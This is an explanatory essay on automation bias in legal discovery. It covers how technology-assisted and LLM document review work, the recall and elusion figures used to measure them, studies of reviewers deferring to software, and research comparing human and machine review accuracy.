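# Automation bias in professional document review: when reviewers defer to a trained model

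## How a trained model takes part in document review, and what it means to defer to it

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgement. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among people working with automated cockpit aids. It is now a practical worry in large lawsuits, where a trained model scores or labels hundreds of thousands of documents and lawyers decide how to use the results. Lawyers read some of those documents with the model's answer on the screen, but nobody reads most of the others because the model ranked them low.

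### What discovery demands, and who does the reading

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over the documents the other is entitled to. One side sends written requests, and the other searches its own files. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, observe that an adversarial setting may give the reviewer little incentive to make the best possible search.

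Reviewers mainly judge whether a document is responsive and whether it is privileged. A document is responsive if it falls within what the other side has asked for, and privileged if the law protects it from disclosure, chiefly because it records confidential legal advice. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* describes the usual order, in which lawyers identify the responsive documents and then decide which of those they may withhold. The other side loses evidence when reviewers miss a responsive document, and receives the client's legal advice when they miss a privileged one.

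Contract reviewers, lawyers hired for the project by a firm or a staffing company, do much of the first reading. Associates, the firm's own junior lawyers, check samples and decide doubtful cases. A supervising lawyer interprets the requests and is responsible for the outcome. According to Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, a more senior reviewer normally re-reads only a portion of the documents in a manual review. One person's single decision determines how the vast majority are handled.

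### One review from collection to production

Suppose a factory sues a pump manufacturer and requests all documents about leaks from a certain shaft seal. The manufacturer's lawyers copy the email and files of the staff involved, remove duplicates, and narrow the rest by date and person, which leaves 100,000 documents. Lawyers call this narrowing "culling", and no later step can find a document that it removed. Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks too often cover only the review and ignore the discarded documents.

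An associate who knows the case then reads 2,000 documents chosen at random and marks each one responsive or not. If 8% of the collection is responsive, she will find about 160 examples. Random reading takes longer when responsive documents are rare. If one document in *N* is responsive, finding *k* of them takes about *kN* readings. Many teams therefore use a search engine to find their first examples. This does less harm than culling by keyword, because the search doesn't remove any documents from the collection.

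Half of the associate's 2,000 decisions train the model. The other half, the control set, stays aside for measurement. Training differs in kind from keyword search, as Brown (2016), in *Peeking inside the Black Box*, stresses for an audience of lawyers: a search retrieves documents that match chosen words, whereas a trained classifier sorts documents by their resemblance to examples that a lawyer has already labelled. In the system that Cormack and Grossman published, the software drops very common words, reduces the others to their stems, and represents each document by the words that remain. A standard method called a support vector machine then computes a weight for each word so as to separate the two groups of examples. In its simplest form the score of a document is

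score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* measures how prominent a word is in the document, each *w* is the weight that training gave the word, and *b* is a constant. "Leak" and "gasket" will probably get positive weights here, and "payroll" a negative one.

The software scores the remaining documents and ranks them from highest to lowest. The team uses the control set to estimate how many responsive documents each possible cut-off would leave behind, then picks a cut-off. Suppose reviewers read the 13,000 highest-ranked documents. With the associate's 2,000, people have now read 15,000. The lawyers take the documents marked responsive, withhold the privileged ones, and produce the rest to the factory. The 85,000 unread documents form the discard pile, which practitioners call the null set.

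### Recall, precision and elusion

Three fractions describe how well such a review went. Computing them exactly requires the true status of every document, which no real team knows. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Truly responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Read and marked not responsive | 400 | 7,100 | 7,500 |
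| Discard pile, unread | 1,600 | 83,400 | 85,000 |
| Whole collection | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, here 6,000 of 8,000, or 75%. Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are, here 6,000 of 7,500, or 80%. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is responsive, here 1,600 of 85,000, or about 1.9%. Although that percentage is low, those 1,600 documents are a fifth of everything the factory was entitled to. The table also shows that the cut-off lost these 1,600 responsive documents, while reviewers missed another 400 that they had open in front of them.

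During a review, reviewers can judge precision much more easily than recall. Cormack and Grossman recount a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches for 51 information requests, stopping when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good throughout. The study involved no trained model, so it isn't evidence of automation bias, but it does show that reviewers can learn little from the documents they see about the ones they have missed.

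### Continuous active learning and LLM review

The pump review is a form of technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model trained on human decisions predicts which documents are responsive. A person chose its training examples. In another version, the software selects the documents it classifies with the least certainty for people to label. Either way, once training ends, the model labels the whole collection, and people generally re-read the documents it labelled responsive.

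In continuous active learning (CAL), training continues throughout the review. Grossman and Cormack rank the method above its rivals, but they also developed it and advocate its use. Their 2015 version starts with one responsive document, either a real one or one written from the request. The software adds 100 random documents, provisionally labelled not responsive, then trains and selects the highest-scored unread document for a reviewer to code. It adds the reviewer's decision to the training set, picks 100 new random documents, retrains, and selects the next batch. Each batch is a tenth larger than the one before, rounded up. The cycle repeats until responsive documents become scarce. One stopping rule ends the review when the documents marked not responsive outnumber those marked responsive by more than 1,000. Under this rule, a team that had marked 7,000 documents responsive would stop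 after marking just over 8,000 not responsive, having read about 15,000.

Under CAL, no one fixes a cut-off in advance, and the discard pile is whatever remains unread when the review stops. Documents generally don't get a second reading, so the reviewer's decision is usually final. The model also trains on that decision, so if she accepts a bad suggestion, it retrains on her mistake.

LLM review replaces the training examples with written instructions. The lawyers describe the dispute, the people in it and what counts as responsive, and a large language model applies that description to each document, returning a label and usually a reason. The lawyers test the instructions on a sample, reword them where the labels look wrong, and then run them across the collection. Much of the human judgement therefore goes into writing the instructions instead of labelling documents. Examples can still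 play a part, because developers also use them to tune language models. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025) describes open-source models that overtook commercial ones at judging document relevance after such tuning. Researchers now treat LLM review as a separate method, as the title of *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) indicates.

### The two errors of automation bias

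The classic experiment on automation bias used students and a flight simulator. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* reported it to the industry in 2000. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

In one experiment, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the map or a gauge called for it. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

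Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls this an omission error: a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. The six wrong directives produced commission errors, in which a person follows the aid without checking other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

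Researchers have proposed several causes, one of which is divided attention. The joystick task was continuous, so checking a gauge took attention away from it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built their 2010 review of complacency and bias around this idea, arguing that both experts and novices monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's data give the idea only partial support. The aided students tracked the target no better than the others and rated the work just as hard, so her measures showed no sign that the aid had freed any attention.

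Trust learned from past accuracy is another possible explanation. Someone who checks the gauges after each message finds, nearly every time, that the check was unnecessary. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did commit more errors of both types. Their trust was not blind, though, since they estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Skitka's report is unclear about whether the more distrustful students made fewer errors. She writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table appears to show fewer errors among students who estimated more failures.

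Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong directives, and this was the strongest correlation in the table (0.66, among 39 students). They answered that question afterwards, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors of both types as people working alone. Telling participants that they must verify each directive, or printing the word "Verify" beside it, did not help either. Teaching them explicitly about the two types of error reduced the number of wrong directives they followed, from 3.84 of six under ordinary instructions to 2.59.

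### The same errors in a document review

Suppose an email about draughty windows in the pump company's canteen scores near the top because it is full of the words "seal", "leak" and "replace". A reviewer who marks it responsive because of its score has made a commission error. She may have skipped the text, or she may have read it, had doubts, and deferred to the score anyway. Skitka distinguished these two explanations, and they call for different remedies, since telling reviewers to read the text won't help those who already read it and then defer to the score.

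Suppose a one-line message reads, "Same trouble as Rotterdam, ring me, don't write." It contains none of the expected words, so it ranks 61,000th and nobody opens it. This is an omission error, but whereas the student in the cockpit could look at the gauges at any moment, a contract reviewer cannot look at a document that the software never puts in her queue. Responsibility for the failure to look therefore belongs mostly to whoever set the cut-off. Teams can seldom afford to read everything, so setting a cut-off is not in itself a bias. A team shows bias when it treats a low score as a finding that a document does not matter, and never reads documents below the cut-off to check.

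### Why agreeing with a model is often right

Despite their errors, the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. Following the aid was usually correct. A high rate of agreement between reviewer and model therefore proves nothing by itself, and agreement and error need separate terms.

Deference means adopting the model's answer, whether right or wrong. Over-reliance is the narrower case of adopting a wrong answer that the reviewer would have avoided without the model. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct answer and so making an error. An overturn is any human decision that differs from the model's suggestion, whichever was right.

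Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are correct. She accepts 880 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Her rate of deference is 94%, and she makes 920 correct decisions, 20 more than the model alone. The 20 correct suggestions she rejected are under-reliance. Of the 60 wrong ones she accepted, she might have misjudged, say, 25 without any help, so the other 35 are over-reliance. Her supervisor's report shows only the total of 60 overturns and doesn't separate the 40 improvements from the 20 mistakes.

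Counting cases of over-reliance requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided alone and what the right answer was, and both are hard to establish. Grossman and Cormack note that two reviewers who each mark 100 documents relevant will probably have no more than about 67 in common, so in practice a "wrong" decision is one that disagrees with whoever the team has agreed to treat as the authority.

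### Three kinds of opacity

Checking a suggestion would be easier if the reviewer could see where it came from, but often she cannot. Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine thinks* sorts the reasons into three forms of opacity.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a reviewer may not know how a model works. A company may keep its method as a trade secret, and Cormack and Grossman mention two eDiscovery providers that did well in public evaluations with proprietary systems. Cormack and Grossman published their own procedure step by step, so this kind of secrecy is a commercial choice that a customer can negotiate.

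A system can also be opaque because its user lacks the training to understand it. A lawyer who has never heard of stemming will not think to ask how it affected the product names in her case. Brown thinks a diligent lawyer can readily learn the basics, and argues that the profession can no longer "blindly accept 'black box' results".

The last form of opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Even the simple word-weight model may have tens of thousands of weights. An engineer can print them all and still be unable to explain, in terms a lawyer would recognise, why the canteen email outranked the message about Rotterdam. A large language model has billions of weights. The reason it gives with each label is more output from the same model, not a record of the computation that produced the label. Disclosure clauses and training courses do not remove this kind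 of opacity, but a lawyer can still compare the model's answers with documents that people have read.

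## Choosing a tool that lawyers cannot fully inspect

The choice of review software determines much of what a reviewer can later check, including whether her screen shows a score and whether anyone can turn that score off. The evidence on how lawyers choose this software comes mostly from interviews and surveys, so it covers what they say about the tools more than how they use them.

### Little curiosity about how the tools work

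*Who needs imagination* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) draws on interviews with 20 US legal professionals who design, use or buy e-discovery systems, and on 15 hours of software training videos. The researchers found little knowledge of the algorithms or interest in them, despite how much these systems shape legal work. A senior partner summed up his colleagues' attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." A consultant said that nobody questions a thing once it is software, and called this a trap. Many interviewees, though they had volunteered or been recommended as leaders in the use of TAR, suggested that the researchers talk to someone else at the firm. Some turned out to know a good deal once they began talking.

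The training videos did little to prompt questions. About three quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the industry leader, explains how to navigate the interface. Craig Ball, who writes training materials on TAR, tells of a colleague who defended her ignorance by saying that she didn't need to know how planes stay up to fly on one. Ball replies that this is fine for passengers but not for pilots. Passengers can also rely on regulators to certify aircraft, whereas Lurie and Mulligan point to a lack of standards for the performance, testing and validation of TAR.

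They contrast their interviewees with judges in an earlier study by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who said they preferred their own opinion to a risk score on a page. Part of the difference may be that lawyers supply the examples that train a TAR model and can look up its prediction for any document, which may make them feel they understand it. The kind of work may also matter. Attorneys prefer to delegate the first reading of documents, according to an interview in CCBJ, a trade magazine for corporate lawyers. A partner who has always left that reading to contract reviewers gives up less by handing it to a model than a judge does by handing over a bail decision.

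### Why buyers seldom have to ask

Lurie and Mulligan offer three explanations for the lack of curiosity. The first is that lawyers have passed the technical work to a new group of specialists. Law firms hire litigation-support staff, and both the staff and the lawyers rely on vendors to explain what the tools do. One interviewee said that attorneys lack the skills in statistics, linguistics and information retrieval that the work requires. Another said that his firm had almost never seen a statistical measure in a review protocol that could withstand basic scrutiny. He was explaining why clients need his firm, so he had a reason to exaggerate the problem. Still, the division of labour causes difficulty, because choosing technical settings such as the cut-off involves legal judgement.

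Market pressure is the second explanation. Vendors increasingly contract directly with law firms' corporate clients, who may tell the firm which platform to use. General counsel have to show their boards that costs have fallen. Marketing materials often cite a 2012 study by the research institute RAND that, according to Lurie and Mulligan, found that TAR cut discovery costs by up to 70%. Some firms also buy the tools for their own marketing, which one interviewee named as the main motive. A consultant described orders from senior leaders to adopt AI, perhaps after one of them had heard a speaker at a conference. The lawyer who supervises the reviewers has the best reason to test the tool but may have had no say in buying it.

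The third explanation is that discovery rules make some failures visible and hide others. If the manufacturer accidentally sends the factory a privileged memo, both sides will probably find out. Parties therefore negotiate "claw back" agreements, which let a party retrieve such a document without giving up the privilege. Interviewees were keen to talk about this risk but generally unconcerned about responsive documents that the model had wrongly rejected. When they routinely re-read the model's selections, they looked almost exclusively at the documents marked for production, to remove privileged ones and false positives. The factory cannot complain about a message it doesn't know exists, so a team that works this way rarely learns of its omission errors.

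One interviewee did worry about the software. Where nobody checks document by document, this interviewee would be "much more worried about the software than the human", because a lawyer can blame a contract reviewer for a mistake but cannot blame a program. The interviewee thought blaming the vendor might be possible but was unlikely to work. On this reasoning, automation moves responsibility from the temporary reviewer to the senior lawyer, who in any case answers to the court for the result, and this ought to make senior lawyers more careful buyers. Lurie and Mulligan treat the worry as an exception, however, and most of their interviewees seemed content to leave the interpreting to other experts.

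Twenty interviews can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is, and the paper doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. Several of its most quotable lines come from consultants, whose income depends on lawyers knowing less than they do. The researchers also did not watch anyone review documents. Their evidence is about buying tools without asking questions, and a firm that does this may still employ reviewers who read carefully and overturn bad suggestions.

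Some lawyers have been willing to learn how these tools perform. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted the TREC Legal Track, a series of public tests of software for finding documents in lawsuits. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) reconstructs its history from archives and interviews with its coordinators. Lawyers and computer scientists worked through an extended role-play of a lawsuit, and the lawyers largely drove the design and goals of the evaluation. They connected statistical measures to the purposes of discovery and began to ask how well manual review worked. But they were a small group in a purpose-built exercise, and a firm that buys TAR today can cite their work without repeating any of it. The tests also covered the systems entered at the time, which may have little in common with the product now on sale.

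### Software that lets a lawyer argue back

The interviews belong to a larger project. Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, describe interviews with people at the companies that develop and sell TAR systems and with the legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. Lurie and Mulligan cite an article from that project, *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*, for details of their method, so the publications shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another. Mulligan and Kluttz object to governance that leaves lawyers as "relatively passive recipients of system wisdom" who must go to court or to a regulator to challenge the system's output.

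*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter by Kluttz, Mulligan and Nitin Kohli, argues for contestability, which means that professionals can challenge a model's predictions within the software as they use it. Its example is lawyers' use of predictive coding. In its view, the more familiar remedies of transparency and explanation fall short. Transparency doesn't remove the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. Explanations are difficult because people explain a decision by picking out a few reasons that matter to the listener, and a model that weighs 500 features has no obvious short list. The right selection may also change from case to case. The chapter adds that research had not settled whether explanations lead people to more correct decisions.

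The chapter borrows a working design from a team that built software to assess psychotherapists. That team proposed releasing a system in stages to expert users who can give feedback, letting users trace each prediction back to what it was based on, and letting them ask questions and record disagreements. The chapter adds that professionals should choose settings such as thresholds to suit the job and make them visible to everyone using the system, instead of accepting the vendor's defaults.

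In the pump review, a contestable tool would let the reviewer open the canteen email, see that "seal" and "leak" had raised its score, and test how the score changes without them. She could record that emails about the building are irrelevant, and the model would learn from that correction. The supervising lawyer would see the cut-off as a decision recorded under his name, with an estimate of how many relevant documents fall below it.

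The chapter calls contestable design a research agenda, not a set of settled techniques, and argues for it from principle, without a trial on lawyers. Even better screens cannot help reviewers contest predictions that nobody sees, such as the one for the message about Rotterdam. For omission errors, the useful part of the proposal is that lawyers should set the cut-off themselves, which helps only if they have some idea of what lies below it.

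### Comfort in numbers that users struggle to interpret

A small study of contract software gives some idea of what happens when professionals can question a model's results and retrain it. The software, sold by Kira Systems of Toronto, finds dates, parties and clauses in contracts. Its Quick Study feature let users train their own models by highlighting examples. One screen reported hits, misses and false hits, along with recall, precision and a score combining the two. Another listed the passages where the model's results differed from the user's highlighting, and the user could then change the highlighting and retrain the model.

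Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues interviewed nine of these users for *Dancing with the AI Devil* (2020). Three of the four researchers worked for Kira, which recruited the participants from its own customers, so satisfied users may be over-represented. The participants averaged two years' experience with the software. The paper's summary describes them all as legal professionals, but according to its description of the method, only five had a legal background.

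Participants found it hard to say exactly what the accuracy scores meant, but all nine took comfort in them. Some compared a score to a student's grade, which roughly indicates how the student would do on a test today. Participants didn't regard the scores as absolute, and they knew that a model might do badly on a type of document that was not in its training data. They also relied on spot checks, which one participant described as a guard against becoming "overly reliant on Kira".

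These users looked at individual errors and tried to work out why the model had made them. But they also changed how they highlighted after seeing what the model did with their examples. One participant saw the disagreements as a grade on their own work, saying that the software was "telling me how good I was at highlighting". Some of this adjustment is sensible, since a model cannot learn from inconsistent examples, but it becomes a problem when the same highlights are used to measure the model's accuracy.

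Kira used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the user's examples into five parts, trains the model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats the process until each part has served as the test. The resulting score measures agreement between the model and that user. Suppose she has highlighted 100 indemnity clauses and the model finds 80, a recall of 80%. She looks at the misses, decides that ten oddly worded clauses don't belong, and removes her highlights from them. If the model still finds the same 80, its recall is now 80 out of 90, or 89%, although it has found no more clauses than before. The score rises whether or not she was right to remove those ten.

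Mikhail and colleagues warn that users may chase higher scores at the expense of a robust model. They also consider presenting recall to users as the proportion of examples on which the system agreed with them, though they concede that this is not the most accurate description. It would be an honest label for Kira's own score, and would make clear that users were reassured partly by their own earlier decisions. They didn't compare the finished models with an independent reading of the contracts, so nobody can say whether the changes in highlighting made the results better or worse.

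### Slow adoption, low trust and rising use

TAR spread more slowly than one would expect if lawyers trusted software as readily as some of these interviewees suggest. According to Delgado and colleagues, a handful of litigators were introduced to it in 2008, and it was first used in a civil case in 2012. By 2015 a vocal group of judges and lawyers was advocating it for large cases. In an earlier survey by FTI Technology, which sells e-discovery services, 57% of practitioners predicted that predictive coding would be a key tactic in 2015. Practical Law (2018), a magazine for practising lawyers, observed that the technology had not become commonplace as quickly as many had anticipated.

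Only some of the reasons for the delay involve distrust of the results. Delgado and colleagues note that lawyers have good reason to fear missing documents, because discovery often decides a case. They also say the profession has long been reluctant to let new kinds of expertise into its procedures. Commentators have worried that junior lawyers would lose the work they learn from, that technicians without a lawyer's ethical duties would influence legal decisions, and that a party might need costly experts to run TAR or to audit it. A speaker in CCBJ questioned whether lawyers would put in the time. Some caution was also reasonable given the sales talk, since FTI Technology itself wrote in 2012 that software providers were adding to the industry's hype.

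A lawyer who avoids TAR for any of these reasons cannot wrongly accept its suggestions, so slow adoption is weak evidence about automation bias among lawyers who do use it. The speaker in CCBJ also claimed that everyone had "basically used" predictive coding, and quoted a lawyer who trusted the artificial intelligence more than human reviewers. Most firms may well have tried the technology once while few used it routinely, and the same firm can employ both lawyers who are enthusiastic about it and lawyers who avoid it.

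Surveys from 2026 report a good deal of distrust. They ask about AI in legal work generally, not about document review alone.

| | LexisNexis | Paragon, as reported by Legal Cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's business | Sells legal information and AI tools | Recruitment |
| Respondents | 543 UK legal professionals | More than 250 legal professionals |
| Use | 94% adoption of generative AI | 62% expect their team's use to rise over the next year |
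| Stated doubts | 83% worry about inaccurate output, 52% about relying on AI too much | 42% have little or no trust |
| Reported behaviour | No figure for checking or correcting output | 67% have had to override or correct output |

LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that worry about inaccurate output had risen from 57% at the beginning of 2024, despite greater use of AI. It also found that 81% of lawyers felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. LexisNexis sells such AI, so this figure calls for more caution than the others. In Paragon's survey, reported by the legal news site Legal Cheek, only one in five respondents placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, yet document classification was among the functions their teams had automated most.

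The LexisNexis figures support the conclusion that lawyers are increasingly using tools they don't trust, but Paragon's support it only weakly. If the same people answered both LexisNexis questions, at least 77% of them belong to the adopting group and also worry about accuracy. In Paragon's figures, the 42% with little or no trust and the 62% who expect more use could overlap by as little as about 4% of respondents, so they could be mostly different people. Lawyers' use of a tool also needn't reflect trust when a client or managing partner has chosen it. Endo's *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* lists the growth of electronic records among the causes of TAR's spread, and a team with a million emails may adopt TAR simply because it cannot read them all.

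Stated trust differs from reliance. Someone who tells a survey that she distrusts AI may still accept 98 out of 100 suggestions. Paragon's finding that 67% of respondents have overridden or corrected an output is the closest either survey comes to measuring behaviour, but that 67% would include a lawyer who has accepted a thousand outputs and changed one. Like a supervisor's count of overturns, the figure also mixes good corrections with mistaken ones and leaves out the wrong outputs that lawyers accepted.

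The firms that buy these tools have not supplied the missing evidence about the tools' effects. Linna and Curle (2021) reported on 112 interviews with people who make technology decisions at 66 law firms. They concluded that even more data was needed to establish whether legal innovations were having the promised effects. The study was a collaboration between Northwestern University and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal technology.

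### What to ask the seller

Lawyers in the LexisNexis survey most often said they look for data privacy and security (59%), transparency about how AI is used (40%) and human oversight (39%) in a new technology provider. These matter, but a tool could satisfy all three and still miss half the responsive documents. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths, whom LexisNexis interviewed, said that buyers need evidence beyond the vendor's assertions. Buyers who cannot inspect the model can still ask how it performed and who checked the results.

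**What documents did you test it on?** A model that does well on tidy office email may do badly on scanned inspection reports, engineers' shorthand or messages in two languages. Kira's users found that errors in the text of scanned pages could change what their models picked up. The buyer should also ask how rare the responsive documents were and whether the developers had tuned the system on the same collection. The answers help her judge how well the result is likely to carry over to her own case. If the seller can't describe the test documents, she can learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure.

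**What recall did the tool reach, and what did that figure measure?** In the pump review, people opened 6,400 of the 8,000 responsive documents but marked only 6,000 of them responsive. A seller could truthfully advertise 80% recall for the ranking, although the review as a whole achieved 75%. The review's true recall would be even lower if keyword culling had already removed some responsive documents. The buyer also needs to know how many documents people had to read to reach the advertised recall, since any tool reaches full recall if they read everything. She should also know how many responsive documents were in the test, because small samples give imprecise estimates. A tool that finds 18 out of 20 has 90% recall in the test, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it finds 72 out of 80, the range narrows to roughly 81% to 95%.

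**Who decided which answers were right?** Ideally, lawyers who understood the dispute decided without seeing the model's output. If the reviewers saw the model's labels first, they may have deferred to them, which would inflate the accuracy reported in the brochure. If the user's own training decisions served as the standard, as in Kira, the figure measures how well the model imitates that user, including her mistakes.

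The vendor should show the firm the actual review screen, including its scores, labels, highlighted passages and written reasons, and say which of these the firm can turn off. The firm should also find out who sets the order of documents and the cut-off, and whether reviewers can record why they disagree with the model. The firm will then know where reviewers will see the model's output, whether they will see it before forming their own opinion, and which decisions the vendor has already made in the default settings.

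A firm choosing a review tool can ask the vendor whether the model's output can be hidden for a test. To measure over-reliance, the firm needs some reviewers to read a sample of documents without seeing any score, label or earlier decision, and the software must store their answers separately from the model's. If the product shows its suggestion on every screen and keeps only the final decision, the firm can count how often reviewers agree with the model, but not how often the model led them to abandon a correct answer.

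## Dividing the judgements between people and the model

Deferring to a model is a mistake only where the reviewer would have decided better alone. If a team working alone would find 60 of every 100 responsive documents and the model finds 75, telling the team to trust its own judgement makes the production worse. Whoever divides the work therefore needs to know how accurate people and models each are on their own. Lawyers have argued about this since 2010, mostly over two studies.

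### The score depends on who sets the standard

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published the earlier study in 2010 as *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*. When Verizon and MCI merged, the US Department of Justice demanded documents for its antitrust inquiry, and more than 200 lawyers read about two million of them. The researchers drew a sample of 5,000. Two new teams of professional reviewers, A and B, each read the sample again, and two e-discovery companies, C and D, classified it with software.

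Teams A and B disagreed about 1,487 of the 5,000 documents. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the researchers, settled each disagreement without knowing the original lawyers' decisions. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report the results under two reference standards in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. One combines Oot's rulings with the decisions on which both teams agreed. The other is the set of documents that the original lawyers produced.

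| | Recall and precision against Oot's rulings and the agreed decisions | Recall and precision against the original production |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 77.1%, 60.9% | 48.8%, 19.7% |
| Team B (people) | 83.6%, 55.5% | 52.9%, 18.3% |
| Company C (software) | No fair comparison | 45.8%, 27.1% |
| Company D (software) | No fair comparison | 52.7%, 29.5% |

One of the companies had based its classifications partly on Oot's rulings, so those rulings weren't a fair standard for comparing people with software. Measured against the original production, the software matched the people on recall and beat them on precision by 7 to 11 points. But switching between the two standards changes Team A's precision by 41 points, even though Team A's decisions stay the same. The study can't show whose decisions were right, but it does support the modest conclusion that software reproduced the original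 lawyers' decisions about as well as a second set of reviewers did.

Oot's standard also overstates the human teams' accuracy, because it counts a responsive document that both teams missed as correctly rejected. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either marked responsive. In a study published in 2000, Ellen Voorhees found overlaps of 42% to 49% among professional information-retrieval experts. She concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for any search system, since people agreed with one another only to that extent.

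### Two software teams against the TREC reviewers

Grossman and Cormack took their own comparison from the 2009 round of the TREC Legal Track, the public tests of litigation software. Eleven teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments for documents responsive to mock requests. For each request a volunteer senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, explained to the teams what counted as responsive. To mark the teams' work, the organisers had law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. A team could appeal any of the reviewers' decisions to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final.

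The organisers wanted to compare software teams. Grossman and Cormack saw that the readings could also stand in for a manual review. They scored the readers against the final rulings and estimated how the same people would have done on the whole collection. To compare with the readers, they chose the University of Waterloo, which was Cormack's own team, and H5, a commercial firm.

The Waterloo team searched for examples, trained a model originally built to filter spam, and then read the highest-scored documents at about three seconds each. H5 wrote many narrow queries, each meant to catch a few documents, and refined them by checking samples. Across five requests, the teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection.

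| Subject of the request | Software team: recall, precision | TREC readers: recall, precision | Who the readers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8%, 91.2% | 75.6%, 5.0% | Mostly law students |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3%, 88.4% | 79.9%, 26.7% | Mostly law students |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5%, 69.2% | 25.2%, 12.5% | Professional reviewers |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2%, 84.4% | 36.9%, 25.5% | Professional reviewers |
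| Football and gambling on it | 76.1%, 90.7% | 79.0%, 89.0% | Professional reviewers |
| Average | 76.7%, 84.7% | 59.3%, 31.7% | |

H5 handled the request about destroying documents, and Waterloo handled the other four. The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant. The readers had higher recall than the software team on two requests, by about 13 points on the accounting rule and 3 points on football.

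The students' precision was only 5% in large part because the target was rare. Working back from the published figures, only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents, or 0.3%, concerned prepay transactions. The students would have found about 1,900 of these. They would also have marked some 36,000 irrelevant documents as responsive, which is only about 4% of the irrelevant documents. When the target is this rare, a reader who correctly rejects 96 of every 100 irrelevant documents will still mark far more irrelevant documents than relevant ones if she has to read everything.

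### Errors that were not close calls

Grossman and Cormack investigated how often professional reviewers miss documents through error and how often they simply take a different view of a borderline case. They examined 211 documents on document destruction and football that reviewers had rejected but that the software team and the Topic Authority considered responsive. They classed 137 of these (65%) as plain errors, including an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. Another 67 were errors of interpretation, in which the reviewer's reading of the request was reasonable but differed from the written guidelines. They considered the other seven open to argument.

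The researchers did this sorting themselves, and a sceptic could question some of it. For example, they count as a plain error the judgement on a January email saying that somebody will be "shredding" until 11am and should then have time to make an appointment. This may refer to destroying documents, but "shredding" could also mean snowboarding. Even a generous reclassification would leave many misses that no one would defend.

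Some of the lawyers who ruled on appeals were also surprised. Delgado and colleagues quote a report in which these lawyers describe "flagrant errors" in the first reading and suggest that human review may be more flawed than the profession acknowledges. But the lawyers saw only decisions that a software team had chosen to contest, so their reaction shows that bad errors occurred but not how common they were.

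A larger count comes from medicine, where researchers preparing a systematic review screen thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to include. Zhen Wang and colleagues, in *Error Rates of Human Reviewers during Abstract Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2020), found an error rate of 10.76% across 329,332 screening decisions. That rate combines wrong inclusions with wrong exclusions, so recall can't be calculated from it. If 5 abstracts in every 100 belong in a review, a screener who rejects all 100 has an error rate of 5% and a recall of zero.

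### The objection from practising lawyers

In 2012 a federal judge in New York relied heavily on both legal studies when he approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and other courts followed. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Humans Against the Machines* that judges and vendors stretched the studies' results well beyond the data. They are a litigation partner, an in-house lawyer at AT&T and two consultants who sell data analytics, and they use predictive coding in almost all their cases.

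Their best point is that the high precision in the TREC data came from software and people working together. People at Waterloo read every document that the team produced and removed the model's mistakes as they went, so no one can tell how much the software contributed. The study therefore doesn't support handing over documents unread, because it tested a different procedure. Grossman and Cormack had written in 2011 that neither team applied technology without human judgement, but people who relied on the article often left this out.

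Who reads the documents has practical consequences. Keeling and colleagues cite a paper in which a senior attorney in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division writes that the Division won't let a company recheck responsiveness while it reviews for privilege. They take this to mean that a lawyer who found an employee's medical records during privilege review could not withhold them as irrelevant.

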